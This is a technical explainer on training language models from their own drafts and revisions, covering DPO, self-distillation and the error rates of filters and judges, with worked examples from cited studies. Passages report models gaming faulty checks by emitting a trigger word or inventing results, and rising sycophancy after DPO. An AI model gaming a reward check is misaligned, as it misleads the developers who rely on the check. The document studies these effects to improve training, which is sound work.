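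The setting β controls how far the model has to move, and a small β allows large changes. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, give 0.03 to 0.1 as common values. They also derive where training would end if it ran all the way to the minimum, with chosen and rejected answers drawn independently:

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × (frequency of y among chosen answers / frequency of y among rejected answers)^(1/β)

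If β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the model itself, DPO teaches the model to copy the chosen answers, exactly as in fine-tuning. At β = 0.1, the ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities is raised to the tenth power. Suppose half of the model's answers and half of the rejected answers end with a question, compared with 60% of the chosen answers. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers would bring the model to 60%. The odds of a closing question are 1.5 times as high among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones, so DPO would multiply the model's odds by 1.5^10, or about 58, and bring it to 98%. Real training stops well before the minimum of the loss, but it moves the model in that direction.

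### The delta learning hypothesis

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can learn from the gap in quality between two answers even when both are worse than its own. The researchers took a public set of preference pairs and removed every answer written by a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained two Llama models on the remaining data, either by fine-tuning on the chosen answers or by DPO on the pairs. Each model's score is its average over eight benchmarks.

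| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on chosen answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The DPO gains are small, but fine-tuning on the same chosen answers cost the larger model 7.8 points.

Geng and colleagues showed the effect more clearly in a toy experiment that defined quality as the number of bold section headings in an answer. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per answer.

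| Training | Headings in chosen answer | Headings in rejected answer | Headings written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning moved the number of headings in the model's answers towards the number in the training examples. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81, with nearly every word made into a heading, although no training answer had more than three. Reversing the pairs lowered the number, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged, so the increase came from the direction of the difference within the pairs, not from DPO itself.

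Another test looked at general answer quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 50,000 prompts, and the researchers paired each answer with one from a 3-billion-parameter model in the same family. They then trained the 8B model with DPO to prefer its own answers, which were by construction exactly as good as what it already produced. This raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while training on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2.

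Geng and colleagues saw the largest gains when they applied the idea to Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had been fine-tuned but had not yet had preference training. It averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. Using DPO to train it to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one raised its average to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 that its developers had reached with much stronger models and GPT-4o as judge. Pairs from the 1.5-billion and 0.5-billion Qwen models still raised it to 59.3, although the 1.5-billion model itself averaged 45.8.

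The labels in these pairs were noisy because the researchers assumed that the larger model's answer was better. GPT-4o's labels matched theirs in 80.5% of cases. When the researchers used GPT-4o's labels instead, the average was 62.9, no better than with the original labels.

Some gaps between paired answers did not help. Training Tülu on pairs that matched an answer from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from the 32-billion or 14-billion model made it worse. Both answers in these pairs were far better than Tülu's own, and DPO lowered the probability of both.

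Pan and colleagues disagree. They found that the quality of the chosen answers matters more than the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers. They started from the same Tülu model and varied the two separately. Better chosen answers, with the gap held roughly constant, raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by a model, by 7.1 to 8.7 points. A wider gap with identical chosen answers raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

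The two results conflict less than they seem to. Geng and colleagues also found that very weak chosen answers gave smaller gains, and that the benefit of a wider gap levelled off at about half a point on a five-point scale. In Pan and colleagues' data, pairing low-quality chosen answers with the worst available ones still raised the win rate from 12.7% to 25.8%. Any gain seems to require a gap, and the quality of the chosen answers affects how large the gain is, at least on AlpacaEval.

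Developers already use the method. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes how further fine-tuning on reasoning written by Qwen3-32B made the model worse. Pairing the same reasoning with much poorer reasoning from a 0.6-billion-parameter model made it useful for training again. The method may need changes to work on other models. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), DPO on these pairs at first lowered accuracy in a model built from many specialised parts, and the developers had to switch off the mechanism that balances work between the parts.

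### Pairing a draft with its revision

Self-revision automatically produces preference pairs, with the revision as the chosen answer and the draft as the rejected one. Nobody has to check each revision, as long as most are better than their drafts.

In the earlier worked example, the reviser repaired 240 of 400 bad drafts and spoiled 30 of 600 good ones. If answers are simply good or bad, only these 270 pairs give DPO information about quality. The good answer is preferred in 240 of them and the bad answer in 30, so minimising the DPO loss multiplies the odds of a good answer by 8^(1/β). Even at β = 1, this raises the share of good answers from 60% to 92%, compared with 81% from copying the revisions. The calculation optimistically assumes that the model can recognise what the repairs have in common.

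With DPO, revisions need to be better on average than their drafts, but they don't need to be better than the model being trained. If the reviser spoils more drafts than it repairs, the average gain is negative and DPO pushes the model the wrong way. In the earlier example, a newer model that answered 85% of prompts well would have got worse by copying revisions that were 81% good, but DPO on the same drafts and revisions could still improve it.

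Like a preference model, DPO doesn't account for how much better or worse a revision is, so it gives a dangerous error, such as a lethal dose, no more weight than a clumsy sentence.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested such pairs in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote drafts for 32,000 prompts, and GPT-4-turbo revised each one while changing as little as possible. In one example, the draft counts two Parisian restaurants in data that lists three, and the revision corrects the number but keeps the outline. For comparison, the researchers paired the drafts with answers that GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch. The table gives the average change in score on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, over 18 checkpoints saved during training.

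| Chosen answer | Training method | June 2024 version | August 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision of the draft | DPO | −1.7 | +2.8 |
| Revision of the draft | APO-zero | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| New answer by GPT-4-turbo | DPO | −6.9 | −4.4 |
| New answer by GPT-4-turbo | APO-zero | −2.7 | −12.0 |

The same strong model wrote the chosen answers in all four rows, but only the revisions helped. A revision differs from its draft mainly where the reviser saw something to improve, while a new answer differs in many other ways too, and DPO learns from all of them. The best of the 18 checkpoints gained 7.65 points, but choosing a checkpoint after seeing the scores inflates any method's result.

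APO-zero, the researchers' alternative to DPO, raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, whereas DPO controls only the difference between the two. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, warns that DPO can make the chosen answer less likely, especially when the two answers are nearly the same. This is a particular risk with drafts and light revisions, which are nearly the same by design. APO-zero pushes the model towards the revisions, so it makes sense only if they are better than the model's usual answers. The developer still has to know roughly how good the revisions are.

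GPT-4-turbo was much stronger than the model it revised for, so these results don't show that a model can learn from its own revisions. *SPaR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to showing this. Its writer and reviser both started as Llama-3-8B and were first trained on a stronger model's answers and corrections. The reviser looked for drafts that broke an instruction, such as one requiring a certain closing sentence, and tried many rewrites until it accepted one. DPO on pairs of these drafts and their accepted rewrites raised the average score on IFEval, a test of following instructions that a program can check, from 78.0% to 80.3% after one round and 81.8% after three.

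That result depends on filtering out revisions that the reviser did not approve. The filter was lenient. In a separate test after the third round, the reviser accepted 90.5% of its own revisions, while GPT-4o accepted 79.0% of them. The training pairs were presumably noisy, but training on them still helped.

*From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support* (2025) reports a similar result for conversations. After training to prefer its own refined replies over its first ones, a model gave better replies on the first try and no longer needed the refinement step.

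A model trained on draft–revision pairs can learn only what revising adds. This is probably why DPO barely changed Bell and colleagues' model, whose drafts were already nearly as good as its revisions.

### What else separates the two answers

DPO strengthens whatever distinguishes revisions from drafts, including differences unrelated to quality. If 85 of every 100 revisions that change a draft's length make it longer, longer revisions outnumber shorter ones by 5.7 to 1. In the worked example, better revisions outnumbered worse ones by 8 to 1. DPO would therefore push the model towards longer answers almost as hard as towards better ones, and could make its answers longer than the revisions, just as it pushed the model past three headings.

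Cheng and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple task in which the model had to write a letter a given number of times, in either capitals or lower case. When the correct answers were in capitals and the wrong ones in lower case, the model quickly learned to write capitals but learned the counting less well than when both were in lower case. In a second task, the model had to write a story that began and ended with given sentences. Training on pairs of correct and wrong answers that told the same story improved the model, while training on pairs that told different stories made it worse than before training.

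Outside toy tasks, the unwanted difference between paired answers can be harder to notice. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's tendency to agree with users more than doubled after its DPO stage. The increase was larger with pairs of strong and weak models' answers than with pairs judged by GPT. The strong and weak models' answers were meant to differ in overall quality, but the strong model's answers also reflected its habits.

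Geng and colleagues' mathematical analysis suggests which errors should cancel. They study a student that sorts inputs into two classes with a linear formula and learns to prefer a better teacher's labels over a worse one's. Each training step moves the student, on average, in the direction of the better teacher's parameters minus the worse teacher's. If α₀, α_c and α_r measure how closely the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher align with the truth (1 is perfect), training helps when

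(α_c − α_r) × (1 − α₀²) > α₀ × overlap

The overlap measures how much the difference between the teachers points towards mistakes the student already makes. Neither teacher has to be better than the student. If a student has more than 2,000 parameters and is 80% accurate, it would improve with at least 90% of randomly chosen pairs in which one teacher is 70% accurate and the other is 60% accurate.

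The guarantee depends on the teachers' errors being unrelated to the student's, and a model's own revisions don't meet that condition. Some related errors are harmless with DPO. If the draft and the revision give the same wrong date for a battle, the error cancels, whereas fine-tuning would reinforce it. But if the draft has the right date by luck and the revision changes it to the model's usual wrong one, DPO strengthens a mistake the model already makes.

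### Simple Self-Distillation

The second result needs no pairs. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026), a different team from the one that ran the chess experiments, had models write one answer to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems. They discarded only empty answers and one-line stubs, ran none of the programs, and fine-tuned each model on its own answers. Qwen3-30B-Instruct went from solving 42.4% of the problems in LiveCodeBench v6, a programming test, to 55.3%, and from 18.3% to 33.6% of the hard ones.

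All six models improved, by 2.1 to 12.9 points. The test has only 131 problems, but Qwen3-30B-Instruct also gained 8.5 points on an earlier version with 374 problems.

It is surprising that a model can improve by training on its own output, because if the answers are sampled from its unaltered probabilities, the expected first update from fine-tuning is exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues changed the probabilities before sampling. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, they used a temperature of 1.6, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. They then kept only the 20 most likely tokens, and of those only the smallest group that together held 80% of the probability. Fine-tuning taught the model these altered probabilities.

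Their explanation distinguishes two kinds of position in a program. At a lock, only one token is right, as when the program has to compare a variable with one particular value. At a fork, several tokens could each begin a valid solution, such as a loop or a recursive call. Sampling at a low temperature avoids mistakes at locks but makes the model keep choosing the same option at each fork, while a high temperature varies the choice at forks but causes mistakes at locks. Training on truncated samples removes the unlikely tokens at both, which leaves one or two options at a lock and several at a fork. The developer can then sample at a higher temperature without causing mistakes at locks.

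In a small simulation, a correct solution had to pass one fork and three locks. Training raised the probability of the right token at each lock from 75% to 94.8%, which raised the chance of getting through all three from 42% to 85%. Five options remained at the fork after training. But truncation favours likely tokens whether or not they are right. At the first step of the simulation, the most likely token was wrong, and its probability rose from 32.9% to 40.6%. The method can therefore remove occasional mistakes, but it will strengthen some of the model's common ones.

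Zhang and colleagues tested whether better sampling settings alone could match the gains from training. Across a range of temperatures, the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored between 41.3% and 43.5%, at least 11.8 points below the trained model. They argue that one setting has to treat locks and forks alike, whereas training can change each differently. However, a model that perfectly reproduced its training samples would behave like the original model with two sets of settings applied in turn, first those used to generate the samples and then those used at test time. The sweep varied only one set, so it doesn't show how well the original model would score if its token distribution were truncated twice in this way.

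In a stress test of the method, the training answers were sampled at a temperature of 2.0 with no truncation. About 62% of them contained no usable code, and many began sensibly but turned into gibberish in several languages. The model trained on them still solved 48.1% of the problems, up from 42.4%. Part of this 5.7-point gain may be luck, because 48.1% was the best result among many checkpoints and test temperatures, all scored on the same 131 problems. Neighbouring settings did come within a point or two, however. At test time, the model needed truncation, and its score fell sharply at higher temperatures.

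Correct answers in the training data can't explain that gain. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the useful information lies in how sampling reshaped the probabilities. Their evidence comes from the simulation and from measurements on one model, and their explanation accounts least well for the gibberish test.

Some smaller models got worse at other tasks. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on the AIME24 mathematics competition and from 47.5% to 31.7% on writing shell scripts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on AIME24, largely because it began answering with blocks of code instead of a number. The two 30-billion-parameter models' scores changed by about two points or less on nearly all such tests.

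### Why other unfiltered answers did harm

Other researchers have found that training a model on its own unchecked answers makes it worse. When Geng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own answers, its average score fell from 63.9 to 62.7 and its score on a programming test fell from 81.6 to 78.0. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Qwen3-4B also got worse after training on its own unfiltered code. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) also trained models on their own code, and only training on the most strictly filtered samples beat the control.

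The most obvious difference is in the sampling settings. Geng and colleagues always took the most likely token, which avoids unlikely tokens at the locks but also removes every alternative at the forks. *Self-Verified Distillation* used a temperature of 0.8 and sampled from the most likely tokens that made up 95% of the probability, so it sharpened the model's distribution slightly and excluded fewer unlikely tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that, without truncation, results depended mostly on the training temperature multiplied by the test temperature and were best when the product was around 1.2. If the Qwen3-4B model in *Self-Verified Distillation* was also tested at 0.8, its product was 0.64, well below that value.

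This account fits the results, but no experiment has confirmed it. The studies also used different models, problems and training lengths, and Zhang and colleagues chose separate test settings for their trained models. Fine-tuning one model on unfiltered samples drawn with each team's settings, and testing every version in the same way, would show whether the settings explain the disagreement.

The breadth of the tests matters too. Geng and colleagues averaged scores across knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and other skills. Zhang and colleagues' smaller models also got worse on some tests outside competitive programming, which a developer who looked only at LiveCodeBench would have missed.

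Simple Self-Distillation shows that training on unchecked first attempts can improve a model. This makes the missing control in He and colleagues' Countdown experiment more important, because such training might account for some or all of the 11.9-point gain from unfiltered revisions. This explanation is less likely for *Constitutional AI*, because Bai and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, where a model should learn almost nothing new from its own unrevised answers.

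## Filtering revisions before training

On the Countdown puzzles, removing incorrect revisions nearly doubled the gain from training, from 11.9 points to 22.0. A program could check Countdown answers exactly, which isn't possible for most tasks, but even a filter that makes many mistakes can improve the training set.

### When an imperfect filter helps

Two rates describe a filter that accepts or rejects each revision. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of good revisions it accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad revisions it accepts. If a share q of all the revisions is good, then

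share of good revisions among those accepted = TPR·q / (TPR·q + FPR·(1 − q))

Suppose 600 of 1,000 revisions are good, and the filter accepts 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. It keeps 540 good revisions and 120 bad ones. The training set shrinks to 660 examples, but 82% of them are good instead of 60%.

The share of good revisions rises exactly when TPR is greater than FPR. This is easier to see with odds, the number of good revisions for each bad one:

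odds after filtering = odds before filtering × TPR / FPR

In the example, filtering raises the odds that a revision is good from 1.5 to 4.5. A filter that accepts half the good revisions and half the bad ones leaves the odds at 1.5 and wastes half the data. If a filter accepts bad revisions more often than good ones, training on everything would be better.

A cleaner training set may also be much smaller. Suppose 600 of 1,000 revisions are good. A strict filter that accepts 30% of the good revisions and none of the bad ones leaves 180 examples. A lenient filter that accepts every good revision and 70% of the bad ones leaves 880, of which 68% are good. The lenient filter may be better if the errors are random and data are scarce, since losing correct examples hurt image classifiers more than gaining wrong ones did. The strict filter is clearly better if a bad revision could recommend a lethal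 dose.

Research on synthetic data suggests that a filter need not be perfect. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) reports that a decent selector can keep a model from deteriorating when it trains on generated data. In one experiment, Llama-2 selected from its own output, and the model trained on the selection did better than the original. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) describes theoretical work on classifiers that uses the same two acceptance rates to determine when an imperfect check is good enough.

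### Rate or Fate

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) found that the difference between TPR and FPR also determines whether reinforcement learning improves a model. In the method studied, the model attempts each problem several times and a check gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. Training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. A good attempt gets a reward of 1 with probability TPR and a bad one with probability FPR, so good attempts earn more on average if TPR is higher than FPR.

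For the simplest case, with one kind of good answer and one kind of bad answer, they derive

rate of change of p = −η × (TPR − FPR) / σ × [p(1 − p)]²

Here p is the probability of a bad answer, η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. All the other factors are positive, so the sign of TPR − FPR determines whether bad answers become rarer or more common. If p is exactly 1, nothing changes, because the model never produces a good attempt to reward. Random errors in the check slow learning but, in this theory, don't change the final probability of a bad answer. If TPR − FPR is 0.5 instead of 1, the model needs roughly twice as much training.

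To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped some of the unit-test verdicts. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems. The table gives averages over five runs.

| TPR | FPR | TPR − FPR | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
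| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The third and fourth rows have the same rates as the strict and lenient filters above. The strict filter did slightly better, perhaps because the model could always write more attempts to replace the rejected ones. A developer with a fixed set of revisions can't do that. The runs ended after two passes through the problems, so they don't show that the models trained with noisy rewards would eventually have caught up.

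The last row shows that a bad check can do much more harm in reinforcement learning than in a single round of filtering. If 60% of the revisions were good, a filter with that row's rates would lower the share to 56%. Reinforcement learning applied the check repeatedly to new attempts, and the model lost nearly all of its ability to solve the problems.

Rad and colleagues injected their errors at random, and the rule is less reliable for errors that follow a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Their check accepted every right answer, but also any answer that contained a particular word. If the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still mostly reasoned correctly, though it improved less than with an accurate check. If the word was "python", the model learned to write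 Python-like code followed by an invented result.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty checks, reports final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% for an accurate check. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even if the check accepted very few wrong answers at first. In these cases, TPR − FPR started close to 1 but fell as the model learned to produce the word.

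In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the trained model worse, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. On an even mix of good and bad answers, 81% accuracy means TPR − FPR is 0.62, which would be ample if the errors were random.

Filtering revisions once is safer in this respect, because the reviser has already written them and can't adapt to the filter. Suppose 1% of revisions contain a phrase that makes the filter accept them every time. If the filter accepts 66% of all revisions, the phrase appears in about 1.5% of the training set, a small but unwanted increase.

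### Preference scores and comparisons

A developer can sample several revisions of a draft, score them with a preference model, and keep the one with the highest score. This tends to select overrated answers. Suppose a revision's score is its true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best-scoring of eight revisions will score about 2 points above average, but only about 1 point of that will come from higher quality, and the rest will come from error.

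Selection still raises quality by a point, but the scores rise by twice that much, so a developer needs a measure that wasn't used in the selection to find out how good the chosen revisions are. If the preference model consistently overrates long or cautious answers, selection will also make the training data longer or more cautious.

Filtering by a fixed minimum score can also keep nearly every revision for one prompt and none for another, for reasons unrelated to quality. A preference model learns only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 points to every answer to one prompt would leave its training loss unchanged. Comparing each revision's score with its draft's score avoids this problem.

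Comparing drafts with revisions misses answers that are bad both before and after revision. In the earlier example with 400 bad drafts, the reviser repaired 240 of them and spoiled 30 good ones, so 810 of the 1,000 revisions were good. Suppose a judge picks the better answer 80% of the time when draft and revision differ in quality, and accepts the revision when they don't. If the developer drops the rejected pairs, the filter removes 24 of the 30 spoiled answers, but it also removes 48 of the 240 repaired ones and keeps all 160 that were bad both times. The share of good answers rises only from 81% to 82%.

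The same comparison would be far more useful for choosing DPO pairs, where it would leave 192 repairs and 6 spoiled answers instead of 240 and 30.

In this example, restoring the draft whenever the judge rejects the revision does worse than using no filter, even though it seems safer than dropping the pair. It recovers 24 good drafts but undoes 48 repairs, which leaves 786 good answers instead of 810. When a reviser repairs eight answers for each one it spoils, restoring drafts helps only if the judge is very accurate.

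### Tests and known answers

A program that compares a final answer with an answer key rarely accepts a wrong one. Its usual mistake is to reject a right answer in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. Gupta and Joshi collected measured error rates for several kinds of check. If 60% of the revisions are good, three of them would give these results:

| Filter | TPR | FPR | Good among accepted | Share kept |
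|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that compare final answers | 89.6% | 0% | 100% | 54% |
| Language model as judge | 83.8% | 33.6% | 79% | 64% |
| Reward model for maths (AceMath-7B) | 60.8% | 2.0% | 98% | 37% |

The first two rates come from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The reward model was tested on artificially corrupted wrong answers, which may be easier to spot than real mistakes, so its low FPR may overstate how well it catches real mistakes.

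Small differences in setup can change an answer checker's results a lot. Four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the answer key. On general science questions, rule-based checkers accepted 35% to 58% of right answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were right.

Mistaken rejections do little harm if they are random, but a filter that always rejects one format removes that format from the training set. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the filter rejected correct answers written in English, and, according to Gupta and Joshi, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

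One remedy is to have a small language model recheck only the answers that the rules reject. In reinforcement learning, this raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. The researchers did not report how many wrong answers the second check accepted.

Tests of computer programs tend to make the opposite mistake of accepting faulty programs, because a program passes if no test covers its fault. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a more thorough set rejected, though on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong. Tests written by a language model can also reject correct programs. In one audit of code repairs, 61.9% of the model-written tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

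Neither kind of check tests the reasoning. A revision that reaches the right number through two mistakes that cancel out will pass, and fine-tuning on it will teach the model both mistakes. Answer keys can also be wrong, and tasks like writing a polite refusal or a letter of condolence usually don't have one.

### Judge prompts

A developer can use a language model to judge whether a revision is good, which works for any kind of text. If the judge is the reviser itself or a closely related model, it will probably miss many of the reviser's systematic errors.

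Suppose that 300 of the 400 bad revisions contain scattered slips and the other 100 repeat the same error. A judge prone to that error accepts 10% of the revisions with slips and 90% of those with the repeated error. Its FPR is still 30%, and 82% of the accepted revisions are still good. But 90 of the 120 accepted bad revisions contain the repeated error. Filtering has cut revisions with slips from 30% of the training set to 4.5%, but raised those with the repeated error from 10% to 13.6%. Most of the errors it removed would have averaged out in training anyway, while the error that the model will learn now makes up a larger share of the data.

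An independent judge can add errors of its own. Take the film whose true score is 8, where the revised scores average 6.5 with a standard deviation of 2. Suppose the revised scores follow a bell curve, and a judge accepts only those within one point of its estimate. If the judge estimates 7.5, the accepted scores average 7.4, much closer to the true score than before. If it estimates 5, they average 5.1, which is further away than before. In both cases the standard deviation falls to about 0.6, so the accepted scores look equally consistent.

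*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off in linear regression, where the filter likewise accepts only data close to its own predictions. The paper proves that filtering reduces random variation but may pull the new model towards the filter's errors. One round of filtered training therefore helps if the original model was noisy and the filter's bias is small.

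Adding judges helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. If two independent judges had the rates from the first example, keeping only the revisions both accept would raise the share of good revisions to 93% and keep 52% of the data. But Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading judge models together gave only about as much information as two independent votes, because their errors were correlated.

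Judges can also remove many of the hard prompts. One judge in the review rejected 49.0% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Suppose a reviser answers 900 of 1,000 easy problems correctly and 300 of 1,000 hard ones. Hard problems supply 25% of the right answers before filtering, but 15% after filtering by a judge with those rejection rates. A spot check of the accepted revisions alone wouldn't reveal this loss, since nothing would be wrong with them.

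Better revisers can make judging harder, because their mistakes are more plausible. As the model writing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers that one judge accepted rose from 32% to 83%. The rates measured for a filter on an older model's revisions may not apply to a newer model's.

In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) had Qwen3-8B judge its own solutions to difficult maths problems and repeatedly revise them in response to its comments. The scores it gave kept rising while accuracy stalled, so selecting by score would have favoured later revisions that were no better than earlier ones.

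The same model was better at finding the mistakes when it could compare the attempt with a correct solution. Wu and Raghunathan trained a judge to work without the solution by having it imitate a copy that was given the solution. On problems that Qwen3-8B usually failed, revising with the trained judge's comments raised accuracy to 27.4%, compared with 20.6% for the untrained judge. At the same acceptance rate, the share of accepted solutions that were correct was three to five times as high with the trained judge. A developer who has worked solutions for the training prompts can give them to the judge directly.

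### Checking facts

A model can check a sum by working through it again, but it can't work out the year of a battle from the question. The evidence suggests that some facts, though not all, are easier for a model to recognise than to recall.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. Every model learned to recognise a fact before it could recall it. With enough training, recall usually caught up, but one small model still recognised facts better than it recalled them.

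Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Neither recall nor recognition was reliable for facts that few texts mention, such as old lottery numbers. Both were good for stock prices, which many texts mention. For facts between these extremes, recognition was better than recall. For example, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 could recall the final score of about half of the NBA games from around 2013, but it accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones.

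If the model filtered scores at these rates, the share of correct scores would rise from 50% to 87%. But the researchers supplied the false scores, whereas a developer has to filter the model's own mistakes. Those are the wrong scores the model was most likely to produce, so it will probably accept them more often. If it accepted 60% of them, the share of correct scores would rise only to 57%.

Models also tend to accept outdated facts. After Davidson and colleagues taught the models a new answer to a question, the models gave the new answer when asked but still confirmed the old one. A judge may therefore pass a revision that names a former head of government as the current one, even though the judge would give the right name if asked. More reasoning made little difference to overall accuracy, and it made OpenAI's models more willing to accept both true and false statements.

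### Self-Verified Distillation

In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang tested how far a model can get with no filter but itself. They gave Qwen3 models questions in maths, science and programming, without answers, tests or a stronger model's help. Each model wrote eight solutions per question and checked them in three stages:

1. The model sees only the solution and guesses the question. It then compares its guess with the real question, which catches solutions that answer something else.
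2. It looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors.
3. It works out its own solution and judges whether the original is complete and correct.

The model repeated each stage five times, and a solution had to pass every time. Lee and Liang then fine-tuned the model on the first passing solution to each question. These solutions were first attempts, but the same checks would work on revisions.

The table gives Qwen3-4B's average change across two tests in each subject. The abstract's larger figures, such as 16.7 points in maths, are sums of the changes on the two tests.

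| Subject | No filter | Full filter |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | +2.4 | +8.4 |
| Science | +3.3 | +5.6 |
| Programming | −1.6 | +4.2 |

The researchers used the same sampling settings in all three subjects, so those settings can't fully explain why unfiltered code did harm while unfiltered maths and science helped. Even with "no filter", they discarded solutions that were incomplete or had no final answer.

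A much simpler filter also helped. When the researchers asked the model only whether each maths solution was correct, again five times, training raised accuracy by 4.9 points, compared with 8.4 for the full three-stage check. The full check's advantage is uncertain because these results come from two short maths competitions. The full check made much less difference on the four maths tests used to choose when to stop training, where accuracy rose by 5.0 points with it and 3.8 with no filter.

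Strict filtering works best when each prompt has many candidates. With one solution per maths question, repeating the checks five times gave a smaller gain than running them once (1.5 points against 3.2), because more checks reject more good solutions. If a good solution had a 95% chance of passing each of the resulting 15 verdicts independently, it would pass them all only 46% of the time. Repeated verdicts on one solution tend to agree, so the real loss is probably smaller, but a developer with one revision per prompt can't replace the good ones that fail.

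When Lee and Liang trained on every accepted maths solution instead of one per question, the gain fell from 8.4 points to 4.9. An easy question might contribute eight accepted solutions and a hard question only one, so the larger set gives more weight to what the model can already do.

They also used the three-stage check at inference, without any training. The original model wrote up to eight solutions to each test problem, checked them and returned one that passed. This could take 168 calls to the model per problem (8 to write the solutions and 160 to check them), compared with one call for the trained models.

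| Model | Test | Original | Checked at inference | Trained on checked solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | AIME26 | 9.7% | 10.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | HMMT | 6.7% | 9.3% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME26 | 59.3% | 68.0% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | HMMT | 39.3% | 45.3% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME26 | 62.0% | 67.7% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | HMMT | 42.3% | 47.0% | 48.7% |

The trained models scored higher in five of the six comparisons, but never by more than 2 points. The two methods are about equally accurate on these tests, as expected if training mostly reproduces the quality of the checked solutions.

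### Spot checks

Whatever filter a developer uses, someone should read a random sample of the revisions next to their drafts, preferably without knowing which is which. Suppose that of 200 revisions, 120 are better than their drafts, 50 are about equal and 30 are worse. If these are scored +1, 0 and −1, the average is (120 − 30) / 200 = 0.45.

Another sample would give a slightly different figure. The standard error is

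√[ (0.75 − 0.45²) / 200 ] = 0.052

where 0.75 is the share of revisions that counted as +1 or −1. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 0.35 to 0.55. The revisions are therefore very likely better on average for prompts like these, provided the reader's judgements are sound. Halving the width of the interval would take 800 revisions.

The same sample can be used to measure the filter if it includes revisions the filter rejects. If "good" means better than the draft, 120 of the 200 revisions are good and 80 are not. A filter that accepts 108 of the 120 and 24 of the 80 has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%. The difference is 0.60, with a 95% interval of about 0.49 to 0.71, so 200 revisions are enough to show that this filter is much better than chance. If those 24 include 9 of the 30 revisions that are worse than the draft, the average among accepted revisions is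 (108 − 9) / 132 = 0.75, up from 0.45 for the full sample.

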